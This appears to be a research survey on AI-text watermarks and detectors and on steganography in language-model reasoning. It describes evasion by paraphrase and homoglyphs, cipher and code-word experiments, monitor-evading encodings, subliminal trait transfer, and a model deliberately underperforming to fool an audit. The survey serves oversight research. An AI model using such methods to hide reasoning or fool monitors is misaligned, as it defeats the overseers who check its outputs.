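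Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, doubt both assumptions. To test whether repeated changes remove the traces of a text's origin, they took two answers to the same prompt and altered one of them, in some cases 1,000 times. They then asked a language model which answer the result came from. The first model was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models correctly identified the source in the rest. The altered texts were therefore far from random samples of good answers. It may even be impossible to turn some good answers into others while keeping every intermediate text good, because every path between two very different stories might pass through incoherent mixtures of both.

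But a text can lose its watermark and still carry traces of its origin. A story, for example, might keep its plot when nearly all its wording changes. In the same study, rewriting texts sentence by sentence removed SIR's watermark in 75% of cases, but the models could still identify where the texts came from.

Harel-Canada and colleagues compared automatic judges of text quality with human ratings of 795 altered texts. The best judge reached an F1 score of only 77%, so errors could accumulate over a long series of changes. The attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average. After human reviewers excluded texts whose quality had dropped, the estimated success rate was 10.5%.

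That average covers 21 combinations of watermark and type of change, including several that never worked, so it understates the risk from an attacker who chooses well. The highest success rate after human review was 49%, for sentence-level changes to SIR. The highest rate for Adaptive, another watermark based partly on meaning, was 18%. The results for the ordinary green-list watermark are hard to interpret because the paper gives its average score before any changes as 0.28, which is far too low if it is a z-score for watermarked text.

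Each estimate after review is based on at most 20 texts and the opinions of volunteers, and the judges date from 2025 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues predicted their assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improve, and a better judge would remove one of the main obstacles Harel-Canada and colleagues found.

### Reversed meanings and forged marks

A watermark that survives rewording may also survive a change that reverses the meaning. Suppose the 200-token example is a medical instruction, and someone changes "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", one of the edits that Frias's drift guard missed. If each word is one token, the change can turn at most two green tokens red. The score drops from 8.2 to 7.8 at worst, and the detector still attributes the text to the model.

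A watermark on sentence meaning isn't necessarily safer, because the encoder may place the reversed sentence close to the original, as the encoder in Frias's guard did. A region around the original large enough to include most faithful rewrites may well include the reversed sentence too.

A high watermark score is evidence that much of the wording came from the model, but it doesn't show that the model produced a particular claim. Someone could therefore make a small harmful change to a harmless answer and use the remaining watermark to blame the provider. The more changes a watermark tolerates, the more of the answer a forger can alter this way. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) examines such trade-offs.

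Forgers can also put a watermark on text that the model never wrote, which *MarkSec* (2026) calls spoofing. The paper notes that spoofing is more effective when the forger has worked out which tokens the watermark favors. A fixed green list is particularly vulnerable because it never changes, which makes it sturdy but also easy to learn. According to *Pin It on Anyone* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026), rewriting text can make some watermarks that identify a user's account point to someone else.

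An ordinary digital signature, by contrast, proves that nobody has changed the signed text, but it fails after a single edit, so it can't be used to identify a paraphrase. With retrieval, the provider can find the stored output even if the text has been reworded, then compare the two and see that "withhold" has become "administer".

*SemTrace* places a watermark in a protected document's factual claims to trace whether a model has used the document. Each bit of the mark encodes a choice between two factual statements, and the detector checks which one a text implies. The bit survives any rewording that keeps the fact, but should change if the fact is reversed. This protects only the claims the mark uses, and checking them requires judging meaning, which a statistical monitor doesn't do.

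### Detectors without a watermark

If the provider hasn't marked or stored the text, a detector has to rely on differences between human and machine writing. Likelihood-based detectors use a language model to calculate how probable each token is, given the tokens before it. The simplest ones average the logarithms of these probabilities, because machine-written text tends to use more probable tokens. *AEyeDE* (2026) describes others that use each token's rank among the model's predictions or measure how far two related models agree. Fast-DetectGPT compares the text with likely alternatives, because machine-written text more often uses the options the model scores highest. Trained classifiers learn the differences from labeled examples.

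Paraphrasing can change all of these measurements because it changes the tokens and their probabilities. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) measured the effect on nine detectors using RAID, a collection of texts from 2024 that covers eight subject areas and 11 text generators. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. The table shows detection rates for AI-written text before and after paraphrasing with DIPPER or replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms. The last column gives the share of human texts flagged after DIPPER paraphrased them.

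| Detector | Unaltered AI text | Paraphrased AI text | AI text with synonyms | Paraphrased human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars (two related models) | 74% | 68% | 30% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-Neo) | 69% | 59% | 22% | 20% |
| Lastde (likelihoods as a sequence) | 41% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Average log-likelihood | 21% | 6% | 9% | 0% |
| RADAR (trained against a paraphraser) | 24% | 21% | 16% | 3% |
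| RoBERTa (trained on ChatGPT answers) | 23% | 19% | 17% | 7% |

Paraphrasing reduced every detection rate, though only moderately for the two best detectors. However, those detectors also flagged 14% and 20% of the paraphrased human texts, far above the intended 1%, so they were partly detecting the paraphraser. This also explains why the AUC for Binoculars rose from 0.85 to 0.94 when Shill and Nandi compared paraphrased AI text with unaltered human text. When they paraphrased both, the AUC was 0.81.

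Whether such a flag is a false positive depends on what the detector is for. A school that forbids all use of AI might want to know that a student had paraphrased an essay by machine, but a publisher looking for invented articles might not. For this reason, *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends building and testing detectors for a specific purpose. It reports that false positives remain a major problem even for Pangram, a commercial detector trained to avoid them, particularly when AI text isn't defined simply by who or what wrote it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on college admissions essays from before the release of ChatGPT. Both had low false-positive rates when only texts labeled "AI" were counted. Counting texts labeled "mixed" as well made Pangram's rate much higher and GPTZero's only slightly higher, but GPTZero's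 rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident labels.

Replacing words with synonyms weakened the best detectors more than paraphrasing did, and it kept the text closer to its original meaning, with an average similarity of 0.92 instead of 0.87. Likelihood-based detectors flag text made of probable words, and a synonym is often less probable than the word it replaces. The substitution also made human text look less machine-like, but the effect on Binoculars was more than twice as large for AI text. The trained classifiers were less affected, but they had detected less than a quarter of the texts before the substitution.

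Some relabelings are easy to undo, such as adding invisible characters to a text or replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look exactly the same. The reader sees no difference, but the detector receives different tokens. With invisible characters, the average log-likelihood detector flagged 98% of human texts. Software that removed these characters before scoring restored 97% of the documents exactly, and all nine detectors returned to roughly their original performance. The software converts all versions of a text to the same form. It can't do this for synonyms, because nothing in the text shows which word the writer started with.

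Cleaning can also cause errors if it merges too many characters. When Shill and Nandi used a much longer list of similar-looking characters, false positives on unaltered human text rose for four of the nine detectors. A list of 47 substitutions caused no such increase and restored detection better overall.

A detector could try to ignore differences in wording by paraphrasing every text before scoring it. Shill and Nandi tested this with 100 human and 100 AI texts, using five paraphrases of each. The AUC of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.95 to 0.81. Unlike the label-invariant properties that fingerprints can test, authorship affects word choice, so a paraphraser that removes differences in wording also removes some of the evidence of who wrote the text.

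Developers of detectors have reported smaller losses from paraphrasing. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) introduces SurpMark, which tracks how surprising successive tokens are to a language model. After T5, an older and less capable model, paraphrased the texts, SurpMark's scores on three datasets fell by less than one point out of 100. Fast-DetectGPT's scores fell by 1.5 to 2.7 points, and those of an improved version of Lastde fell by 0.7 to 5.2. Shill and Nandi used a stronger paraphraser and a strict false-positive rate, so these results don't contradict theirs.

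A detector can also look for traces of paraphrasing. *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (2025) trained a system to recognize machine-paraphrased and machine-translated text as separate categories. The system became more accurate as the paraphrased share of a text increased from 20% to 100%. But this works only if the paraphraser leaves recognizable traces. Shill and Nandi cite studies reporting that rewriting tools built to defeat detectors can still do so, in one case almost completely.

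The length of a text and the model that wrote it can affect detection as much as any rewording. When Shill and Nandi shortened texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR's rose from 24% to 74%, but only because it flagged most short texts, including 61% of those written by people. On unaltered text, Binoculars separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. For randomly sampled text from MPT, an older model, its AUC was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. The texts were collected in 2024, so the rates could be quite different for models of late 2026.

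## Experiments on hidden messages in language-model output

A monitor that looks for hidden messages in a language model's reasoning, the text the model writes before its answer, lacks the key that a watermark detector has. It also lacks the human-written texts that a detector of AI-written text can use to set its threshold. Researchers have therefore begun to test monitors that look at how a text helps its reader.

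### No sample of innocent reasoning

To collect a reference set of reasoning without hidden messages, an operator must already know which reasoning has none. Reasoning from another model is a poor substitute because style varies between models and training methods.

Some overseers instead ask a second language model whether the reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues object that this still relies on a notion of normal text, though a vaguer one. They add that it can miss a well-hidden message that looks entirely normal, and can flag odd wording that is a harmless leftover of training.

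### The steganographic gap

Their alternative assumes that a sender hides a message for a purpose. If the message is useful, someone who can decode it should do better at some task than someone who can't. An auditor can measure that difference without decoding the message.

The measurement needs two readers. The receiver knows the code. The sentinel is a trusted reader of equal ability who doesn't. Both attempt the same task, once with the message and once without it. If U is the best score a reader can achieve, such as the share of correct answers, then

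gain = U(with the message) − U(without it),

steganographic gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain,

normalized gap = 1 − (sentinel's gain / receiver's gain).

Suppose the task consists of yes-or-no questions, and both readers get 50% right by guessing. With the message, the receiver gets 90% right and the sentinel 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. The normalized gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means that three quarters of the receiver's gain is inaccessible to the sentinel.

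The gap doesn't depend on how the text looks, so in principle it can reveal even a message that matches the reference distribution perfectly. The older theory is the special case where the task is to say whether a text contains a code and the receiver always knows the answer. The normalized gap then equals one minus the total variation distance between coded and innocent texts. For single letters and the A–D swap in the four-letter alphabet, the normalized gap would be 0.7.

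Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the gap. The auditor must be able to intercept the message and show it to both readers, test their responses without real consequences, and see the effect within the test. A model's reasoning usually meets all three conditions, with the model as both sender and receiver.

### Ciphers and code words

In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers applied the Rot13 cipher to a random share of the words. The receiver always saw the plain text. It solved 32% of the problems without the reasoning and 91% with it. One sentinel was the same model, and another was a smaller 3-billion-parameter model that solved 15% of the problems unaided.

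| Words in Rot13 | Equal sentinel, accuracy | Equal sentinel, normalized gap | Smaller sentinel, accuracy | Smaller sentinel, normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | −0.02 | 93% | −0.32 |
| 25% | 86% | 0.09 | 76% | −0.04 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.41 | 49% | 0.42 |
| 80% | 39% | 0.88 | 22% | 0.89 |
| All | 28% | 1.00 | 14% | 1.00 |

With the equal sentinel, the gap starts at about zero and rises as the code covers more of the text. The smaller sentinel benefits more from readable reasoning, so its gap starts at −0.32 and is still slightly negative when a quarter of the words are in code. An auditor who flagged only positive gaps would miss that code. Comparing the gap with the −0.32 baseline would reveal it, but the auditor would already need some uncoded reasoning to measure that baseline.

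In a second experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to track a coin through a series of flips. One model reasoned in ordinary words. Another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third could use "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The gap was about zero when a model served as its own sentinel, and 0.92 when the four-word model was the receiver and the ordinary-word model was the sentinel.

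The number of unfamiliar words doesn't predict the gap. The gap is 0.70 when the ordinary model reads the two-word model's reasoning but only 0.29 when the two-word model reads the four-word model's reasoning, although each reader faces two unfamiliar words. Perhaps a reader who already understands "Sun" can work out "East" from the flips around it. When the researchers made a sentinel write longer analyses before answering, the gap shrank and the sentinel stated the meanings of the code words more often.

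In the third experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from examples to write its reasoning in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model solved programming problems while planting a flaw that only one secret input would trigger, and the readers had to recover that input from the enciphered reasoning. After 5,000 training examples, the trained model recovered the input in 87% of cases, GPT-4.1 without this training in 80%, and GPT-5 in 30%.

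GPT-5 often returned an empty response to enciphered text, so its large gap partly reflects missing answers. The success of the untrained GPT-4.1 is also hard to interpret, because the cipher leaves numbers unchanged and the secret inputs in the published examples are largely numbers. The task may therefore require little decoding.

Anwar and colleagues report that the normalized gap grows with training and reaches 1.00 for GPT-5 after 6,000 examples. But by then the trained model recovered only 24% of the secrets, and the gap in percentage points had fallen from 56 to 24, so less hidden information was getting through. Reports of the normalized gap should therefore always include the receiver's own gain.

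None of these three codes is hard to notice. Rot13 and the pair cipher produce gibberish, and "Moon" is a strange word to find in a calculation about coins. The experiments show that the gap responds to codes of increasing strength, but they don't test the gap on a message that matches normal text perfectly, where it would have the greatest advantage over a statistical monitor.

A fourth experiment used an open signal. Researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications in a favorable or unfavorable tone depending on the applicant's nationality, which determined the correct decision in the artificial data. The base model, which had no such training, could also use the tone, and both models decided 88% of cases correctly, so there was no positive gap. This is the intended result, because any capable reader can understand the signal, as with a paraphrase. According to Anwar and colleagues,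 a model in an earlier study of the same task later developed a private code after much longer training.

### What the gap misses

The measured gap between the receiver and the sentinel depends on the task the auditor chooses. In one test, the researchers added sentences such as "I am in evaluation mode" to half of the reasoning texts, then encoded all the words in Rot13 but left the digits unchanged. On a set of harder questions, the sentinel could still use the digits to find the answer, with 68% accuracy against the receiver's 70%. But when asked whether the same text mentioned an evaluation, the sentinel was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while the receiver was right 87% of the time. This is the largest possible normalized gap.

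A hidden message that has no bearing on the task produces no gap. For example, a watermark that identifies the provider doesn't help anyone solve a mathematics problem. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message leaves the gap at zero on all of them. Adding tasks to the list never makes it easier for a message to do this, and a message that does can't improve the receiver's performance on any listed task.

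Missing context can have the same effect. Suppose the hidden bit records whether the right answer matches a coin toss. A receiver that hasn't seen the toss learns nothing about the answer from the bit, so the gap is zero, but one that has seen it can work out the answer. An audit that omits context the model will have in real use could therefore miss a gap that would appear later. It could also miss the gap if the receiver acts on the message only after the test has ended.

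An unequal sentinel causes errors in both directions. If the sentinel is weaker at using uncoded information, the gap can be positive even when nothing is hidden. If it starts from a lower score and gains more from readable text, as in the Rot13 experiment, the gap can fail to reveal a code. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several sentinels, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code.

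The test also requires the receiver to use the message as well as it can. A model that detects the test could deliberately underperform with the message to close the gap. Keeping the sentinel's identity secret would make it harder for the model to underperform by the right amount.

### Paraphrasing the reasoning

An overseer can have another model reword the reasoning before anyone uses it, rather than searching it for a code. This makes the monitor an active warden, like the censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased".

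Anwar and colleagues tested how much of a hidden signal paraphrasing removes. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write loan summaries in which one feature signaled the applicant's nationality, and to accept or reject applicants from the summaries alone. Nationality determined the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. A light paraphraser reworded the text but kept its structure. They instructed an aggressive one to change the formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure while keeping the meaning.

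The model decided every case correctly from the original summaries with each of the six codes. The table shows its accuracy on paraphrased summaries, with 1,000 per code, and the steganographic gap on the originals.

| What signals the nationality | After light paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase | Gap before paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper- or lowercase headings | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
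| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| Added risk categories, such as credit history | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
| Favorable or unfavorable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

The light paraphraser removed only the code based on active and passive voice. The aggressive one weakened all four codes that depend on form or wording, but barely affected the two that depend on the summary's claims. A better paraphraser would have the same limitation, because any paraphraser that preserves the meaning must also preserve a signal carried by the meaning.

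The aggressive paraphraser scrambled the "employment" and "job" code in a partly predictable way but didn't erase it. Accuracy was 38%, while guessing gives 50% on a balanced set of cases. Reversing every decision would therefore give 62%.

Aggressive paraphrasing also damaged the content. A language model compared 600 originals with their paraphrases and judged that the light paraphraser preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive one in 84%. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, 12 years became "a decade and a half".

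These errors affected decisions even when the summaries contained no code. After aggressive paraphrasing, overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, but the share of correct rejections fell from 67% to 59%. Correct acceptances rose from 71% to 74%. Anwar and colleagues attribute the shift to vaguer wording, which removed some of the unfavorable information about applicants.

The gap was positive for all six codes, including the two that survived paraphrasing. Part of the 52-point gap for headings came from the sentinel's unfamiliarity with the style of those summaries. When the sentinel first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points. The researchers planted all six codes, which were simple. A code that a model develops by itself might be noisier and easier to disrupt, or might combine several features.

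A paraphraser can do better if it is trained directly to reduce the gap. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for rewriting the four-word coin reasoning so that the sentinel gained as much from it as the receiver, and penalized the model if the receiver's answers got worse. The normalized gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. The receiver's gain stayed at 51 points while the sentinel's rose from about 4 to 48, so the paraphraser made the hidden information readable without destroying it. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the receiver's answers left the gap at 0.91. The successful method requires training with a model that uses the code, on a task where the code matters.

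Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that information hidden in patterns of reasoning steps survives ordinary paraphrasing better than information hidden in word choice. They also found that a paraphraser given the encoding strategy removes much of the information hidden in reasoning steps.

Anthropic also used paraphrasing as a test in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. According to Anwar and colleagues, the company collected correct reasoning from the trained model and had another model paraphrase it. Anthropic then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on paraphrases performs worse, the original wording may have carried something useful that the paraphrase lost.

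Both outcomes are ambiguous. Equal performance could mean that there was no code, that the code survived the paraphrase, or that neither copy learned to use it. Worse performance could mean that the paraphraser removed a code or that it damaged the reasoning, as the aggressive one did to the loan summaries. The researcher who proposed the method in 2025 acknowledged that both steps make the results hard to interpret.

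### Traits that pass through meaningless data

Even text that contains no message for a reader to decode can change a model that trains on it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate unrelated data, mainly sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often acquired the teacher's trait.

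*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models. Each teacher produced 30,000 number sequences. After filtering, the student trained on 10,000 of them. A control student trained on sequences from a model without the trait. One Qwen student, whose teacher preferred Donald Trump, named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

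The effect was weaker when the teacher generated chess moves instead of numbers, and it hardly appeared in Ministral, one of three models tested. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred. Limiting the teacher to one-digit numbers strengthened the effect, although the researchers had expected this limit to leave less room for a signal.

Filters missed the signal because they looked for malformed sequences or references to the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' number experiments, the format filter removed 23% to 38% of the data, but the trait still transferred. Number frequencies didn't reveal the signal either. When van der Weijden and colleagues plotted them for a panda-loving teacher, the peaks closely matched those of the control. A simple classifier distinguished the two kinds of sequence with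 an AUC of 0.53, barely above chance. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns as invisible to human inspection and adds that similar traits, such as love of lions and love of tigers, need not produce similar data.

Training a student on each teacher's data is one way to detect the signal, so these results don't show that every monitor is blind to it. If the two teachers' data had exactly the same distribution, the students would acquire the trait equally often. They acquire it at different rates, so the distributions must differ.

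A classifier that is nearly useless on one sequence might still work on a whole dataset. If its scores are bell-shaped with equal spread for both teachers, and the AUC of 0.53 reflects a real difference, the average score over 10,000 independent sequences would differ from the control average by about ten standard errors. But this comparison requires control data from the same model without the trait, which an operator who receives a dataset of unknown origin doesn't have.

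In subliminal learning, training on the numbers changes the student model, which is not a relabeling in the strict sense. In a relabeling, signals exchange meanings and the receiver can undo the exchange. Here the numbers had no meanings to exchange, the two models share no codebook, and the student never recovers a message. Because the effect appears after training, an auditor who only showed the numbers to two readers and asked questions might find no steganographic gap.

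The teacher and student do need to share a starting point. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues observed this requirement in both small neural networks and language models. An auditor could therefore train two students on the same suspicious data, one from the teacher's base model and one from a different model, and compare their traits. This would apply the logic of the steganographic gap to training, but a trait that appeared in only one student might also reflect an ordinary difference between the models.

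Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Much of the signal seems to come from rare positions in the data where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that masking these "divergence tokens" during training mostly prevents the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to a steering vector, a fixed shift in a model's internal activity. On this account, instructing the teacher to love owls acts much like adding a steering vector, and the student learns a similar one.

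*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common training shortcut. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is set by its rank. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* mentions another team that also found the effect only with low-rank training but considers it a real mechanism.

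The trait can also be easy to miss in the student. Nief and colleagues got the 50.4% figure with the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) used in the student's training. With an empty prompt, the figure fell to 12.9%. An evaluator who used different instructions could conclude that little had changed.

One defense needs several datasets for the same task. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), it can keep a trait from showing if only a minority of the datasets carry it, but it doesn't stop a student from learning the trait from any one dataset. An auditor can also look for acquired traits in the student without using the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies them by comparing the student's LoRA adapter with directions that represent words in the base model.

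### An untested prediction about encodings

Subliminal signals arise without anyone trying to hide them from a monitor. Mahran considers what would happen if training shaped an encoding until no detector based on one monitor's score could tell coded outputs from ordinary ones. Mahran predicts that such encodings will increasingly replace each output with another that has the same score.

This requires more than an unchanged distribution of scores, because a balanced swap between two equally common scores would also leave the distribution unchanged. If a prompt always leads to the same reply, such a swap changes the score for that prompt, and a detector can detect the change. If the encoding moved that reply to another score 30% of the time, the best detector's detection rate would exceed its false-positive rate by 30 percentage points. Training on enough such prompts should therefore eliminate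 swaps between scores and leave only replacements that keep the same score.

The prediction doesn't apply to a sender that merely tries to get low scores, because its outputs would cluster at low scores and change the distribution. The prediction also requires inputs varied enough to single out each output. A language model seldom gives exactly the same long reply twice, so in practice training might leave some exchanges in place.

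To test the prediction, Mahran proposes training a sender against one monitor, then scoring each output before and after encoding with that monitor and with a second one not used in training. The prediction fails if the first monitor's scores change for individual outputs, even if their overall distribution stays the same. The second monitor's scores show whether the encoding is hidden only from the first. If the second monitor scores some output differently from its coded version, it isn't blind to the encoding under every mix of traffic. An operator would then gain more from keeping such a monitor out of training than from adjusting the first monitor's threshold.

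## Observations of monitors in use

Mahran's prediction is about models that adapt to a monitor during training. People adapt to monitors too, and have done so publicly on social media for more than a decade. But researchers can count only the relabelings they recognize, and usually have to guess why people used them.

### Altered hashtags

In April 2012 Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders. People had used these tags to find one another's posts, and many switched to spellings such as "#anarexia". Readers recognize the word immediately, but a list of the original banned tags does not match it.

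*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) compares these posts with similar ones on Twitter, which had no such restrictions. At least one altered tag appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts but only 15.0% of the Twitter posts. The share rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram after the ban and did not change significantly on Twitter. The Twitter variants were also simpler. Only 23 of the 608 tweets with an altered tag had one more than a single edit away from the standard spelling.

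This is good evidence that the ban caused much of the respelling, although the two platforms may have attracted different users. The figures cover only variants that the researchers could identify, so they miss anyone who switched to an unrelated word.

A misspelled tag gets past a list of banned words, but a histogram of tag frequencies may still reveal it. "#anarexia" is rare in ordinary traffic, so comparing this month's tags with last month's would show it becoming common as the old spelling declined.

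Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) describes a study by Chancellor and colleagues of posts under the altered tags. These posts discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than the wider community's posts did. The article's full title adds that banning words "makes it worse", but this difference can't establish that the ban was the cause. The ban may have pushed people toward more harmful content, or the people already most involved may have been the most willing to learn new tags. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organizations alongside the results.

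### Ordinary words with a second meaning

TikTok users call such substitutions algospeak. For example, they write "unalive" instead of "kill" because they believe the platform's software suppresses the usual word. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) gives counts for ten eating-disorder hashtags on TikTok that it classifies as "moderation evaders". The most common, "#edrecocery", occurred 138 times.

"#edsheeran" is harder to detect than a misspelling. It begins with the abbreviation for "eating disorder", but it is also the name of a famous singer, so a few dozen extra uses would go unnoticed among his fans' uses. The other tags on the videos reveal the second meaning. Of 38 occurrences in the sample, 15 came with "#recovery" and 14 with "#edvent". These proportions are probably higher than on TikTok as a whole, because the researchers' search terms included "edvent" and "EDrecovery".

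The label "moderation evader" is a guess about motives. One of the ten tags, "#anoreksja", is the Polish word for anorexia. "#edrecocery" may have started as a typing error, since C and V are next to each other on most keyboards.

Even people who want to avoid a filter may have nothing harmful to hide. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) used GPT-4 to summarize the descriptions of videos with evasive tags, and the summaries were mostly about recovery and mental health. This differs from Chancellor's findings on Instagram, but the summaries covered only the descriptions, and a video that mentions recovery doesn't necessarily encourage it. If the summaries are roughly right, a platform that removed every video with an evasive tag would silence many people who were trying to get well.

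In 2016, users of the message board 4chan began using the names of technology companies, including Google and Skype, as slurs for ethnic groups. A filter that blocked "Google" would remove mostly innocent posts, and a few thousand hateful uses would barely change the count of such a common word. To find the hateful uses, a monitor has to look at the surrounding words.

### Finding jargon by its context

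On Silk Road, an online drug market that closed in 2013, "popcorn" could mean marijuana. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Reading Thieves' Cant*, introduced Cantreader, a system that finds such words by looking at the words around them. "Popcorn" appears near "eat" and "chocolate" when it means the snack, and near "buds" and "nugz" when it means the drug. A word count can't distinguish the two meanings. The count might be unusually high on a drug forum, but so are the counts of many words with no second meaning.

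Cantreader learns an embedding for each word from the words that appear near it. Embeddings from separate training runs aren't comparable, because training involves random choices. When Yuan and colleagues trained a standard method twice on the same text, the two vectors for a word had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49. Cantreader instead trains a single network on the two collections of text being compared. Each word has a separate vector for each collection, but the network uses the same output weights to predict neighboring words in both, so the vectors are comparable. When both collections were the same text, the average similarity was 0.98.

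Yuan and colleagues then tested a relabeling of their own by replacing five words with five others in a copy of a Wikipedia sample. For example, "archie" stood for "chemist". The similarity between the two copies fell to between 0.45 and 0.67 for the five substitutes, while the average for all words stayed at 0.98.

On real forums, Cantreader makes two comparisons:

- It compares the criminal forum with Reddit. A low similarity suggests a second meaning.
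- It compares Reddit with Wikipedia. If this similarity is also low, the word is probably peculiar to Reddit, and Cantreader ignores it. "Damage", for instance, mostly comes up on Reddit in discussions of computer games.

"Popcorn" scored 0.256 in the first comparison and 0.474 in the second. Yuan and colleagues use the word as their main example, although its first score is above all four thresholds they list for Silk Road (0.094 to 0.214). The example may come from a different training run.

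Cantreader flagged 3,462 words from four criminal forums as jargon. It found 598 of the 774 jargon words the researchers already knew, a detection rate of 77.2%. The researchers also checked 200 of the other flagged words and confirmed 182, a precision of 91%. They don't report a false-positive rate, but if 9% of all flagged words were wrong, Cantreader flagged fewer than 0.5% of the ordinary words in a vocabulary of more than 75,000.

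The number of false alarms is surprisingly low. Yuan and colleagues set the thresholds so that 5% of ordinary words would fall below them if the similarities followed a bell curve. That would produce more than 3,700 false alarms, which exceeds the total number of words reported. Perhaps very low similarities are rarer than a bell curve predicts, or perhaps the reviewers were generous. More than a quarter of the reported words were abbreviations or deliberate misspellings, and it isn't always clear whether those conceal anything. The thresholds also depend on each collection's average, so a forum with no jargon might still produce a list of suspected words. The evaluation includes only criminal forums, so it can't show how long that list would be.

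The detection rate is uncertain too. Some of the known words came from a US Drug Enforcement Administration list, which gives "car" as a code word for cocaine. Yuan and colleagues found no sign that anyone on these forums used it that way, so missing it was not really an error. Cantreader may also have missed jargon that isn't on such lists, and nobody knows how much.

Yuan and colleagues also searched Reddit for the jargon from the criminal forums, together with words that often accompany it, such as "escrow", and found 675 threads related to crime. Of these threads, 48.3% didn't contain the ordinary term for the product, so a search for that term would have missed them.

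Cantreader examines only single words, and each word must appear in at least 20 different contexts in each collection. It also can't compare words that ordinary forums never use, such as "li0n" for a program that disguises malware. For these words, Yuan and colleagues looked at which known jargon had similar vectors, and 478 of the 522 words they found this way were criminal terms.

Cantreader assigns a word to a broad category such as "drug" or "software", and 1,372 of the 3,462 words fell outside its five main categories. *Towards Dark Jargon Interpretation in Underground Forums* (Seyler, Liu and colleagues, 2020) instead tries to match each jargon word to an ordinary word with the same meaning, which is closer to recovering a codebook.

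### A firewall that counts ones

Encryption removes the context that Cantreader relies on, but the encrypted data looks random, which a monitor can treat as suspicious. In November 2021 China's national firewall began blocking connections in which every byte is encrypted, a format common in tools for getting around censorship. Wu, Sippe and colleagues inferred the firewall's rules by sending test data from computers in China to servers in the United States and observing which connections it cut off (*How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, 2023).

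One rule counts the ones in the first packet of data. About half the bits in encrypted data are ones, but ordinary traffic usually has fewer. For example, the packet Chrome sends to open a secure connection averages 1.56 ones per eight-bit byte. The firewall treats a packet as suspicious if the share of ones is close to half, unless the packet looks like text or a common protocol. Cachin objected that no warden would allow prisoners to use a one-time pad, and this rule applies that objection in practice. The firewall can flag random-looking data without finding a hidden message because such data is unusual.

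The count does not depend on the order of the ones or on which bytes contain them. Wu and colleagues sent packets that repeated a single byte value 100 times. The firewall blocked 40 of the 256 values, all with exactly four ones, such as 00001111. A packet of identical bytes has a byte entropy of zero, the minimum, but the rule classified the blocked packets as encrypted. In another test, the firewall allowed a byte with seven ones and a byte with a single one when each was repeated alone. When the two alternated, it blocked the connection because the average was again four ones per byte.

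To estimate false positives, Wu and colleagues applied the inferred rules to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder, without blocking any. They expected almost none of this traffic to come from tools for evading censorship. The rules would have blocked about 0.6% of the connections. About 479,000 of these began with the same six bytes, which would hardly ever happen if they were all fully encrypted, so many were probably false alarms caused by ordinary protocols.

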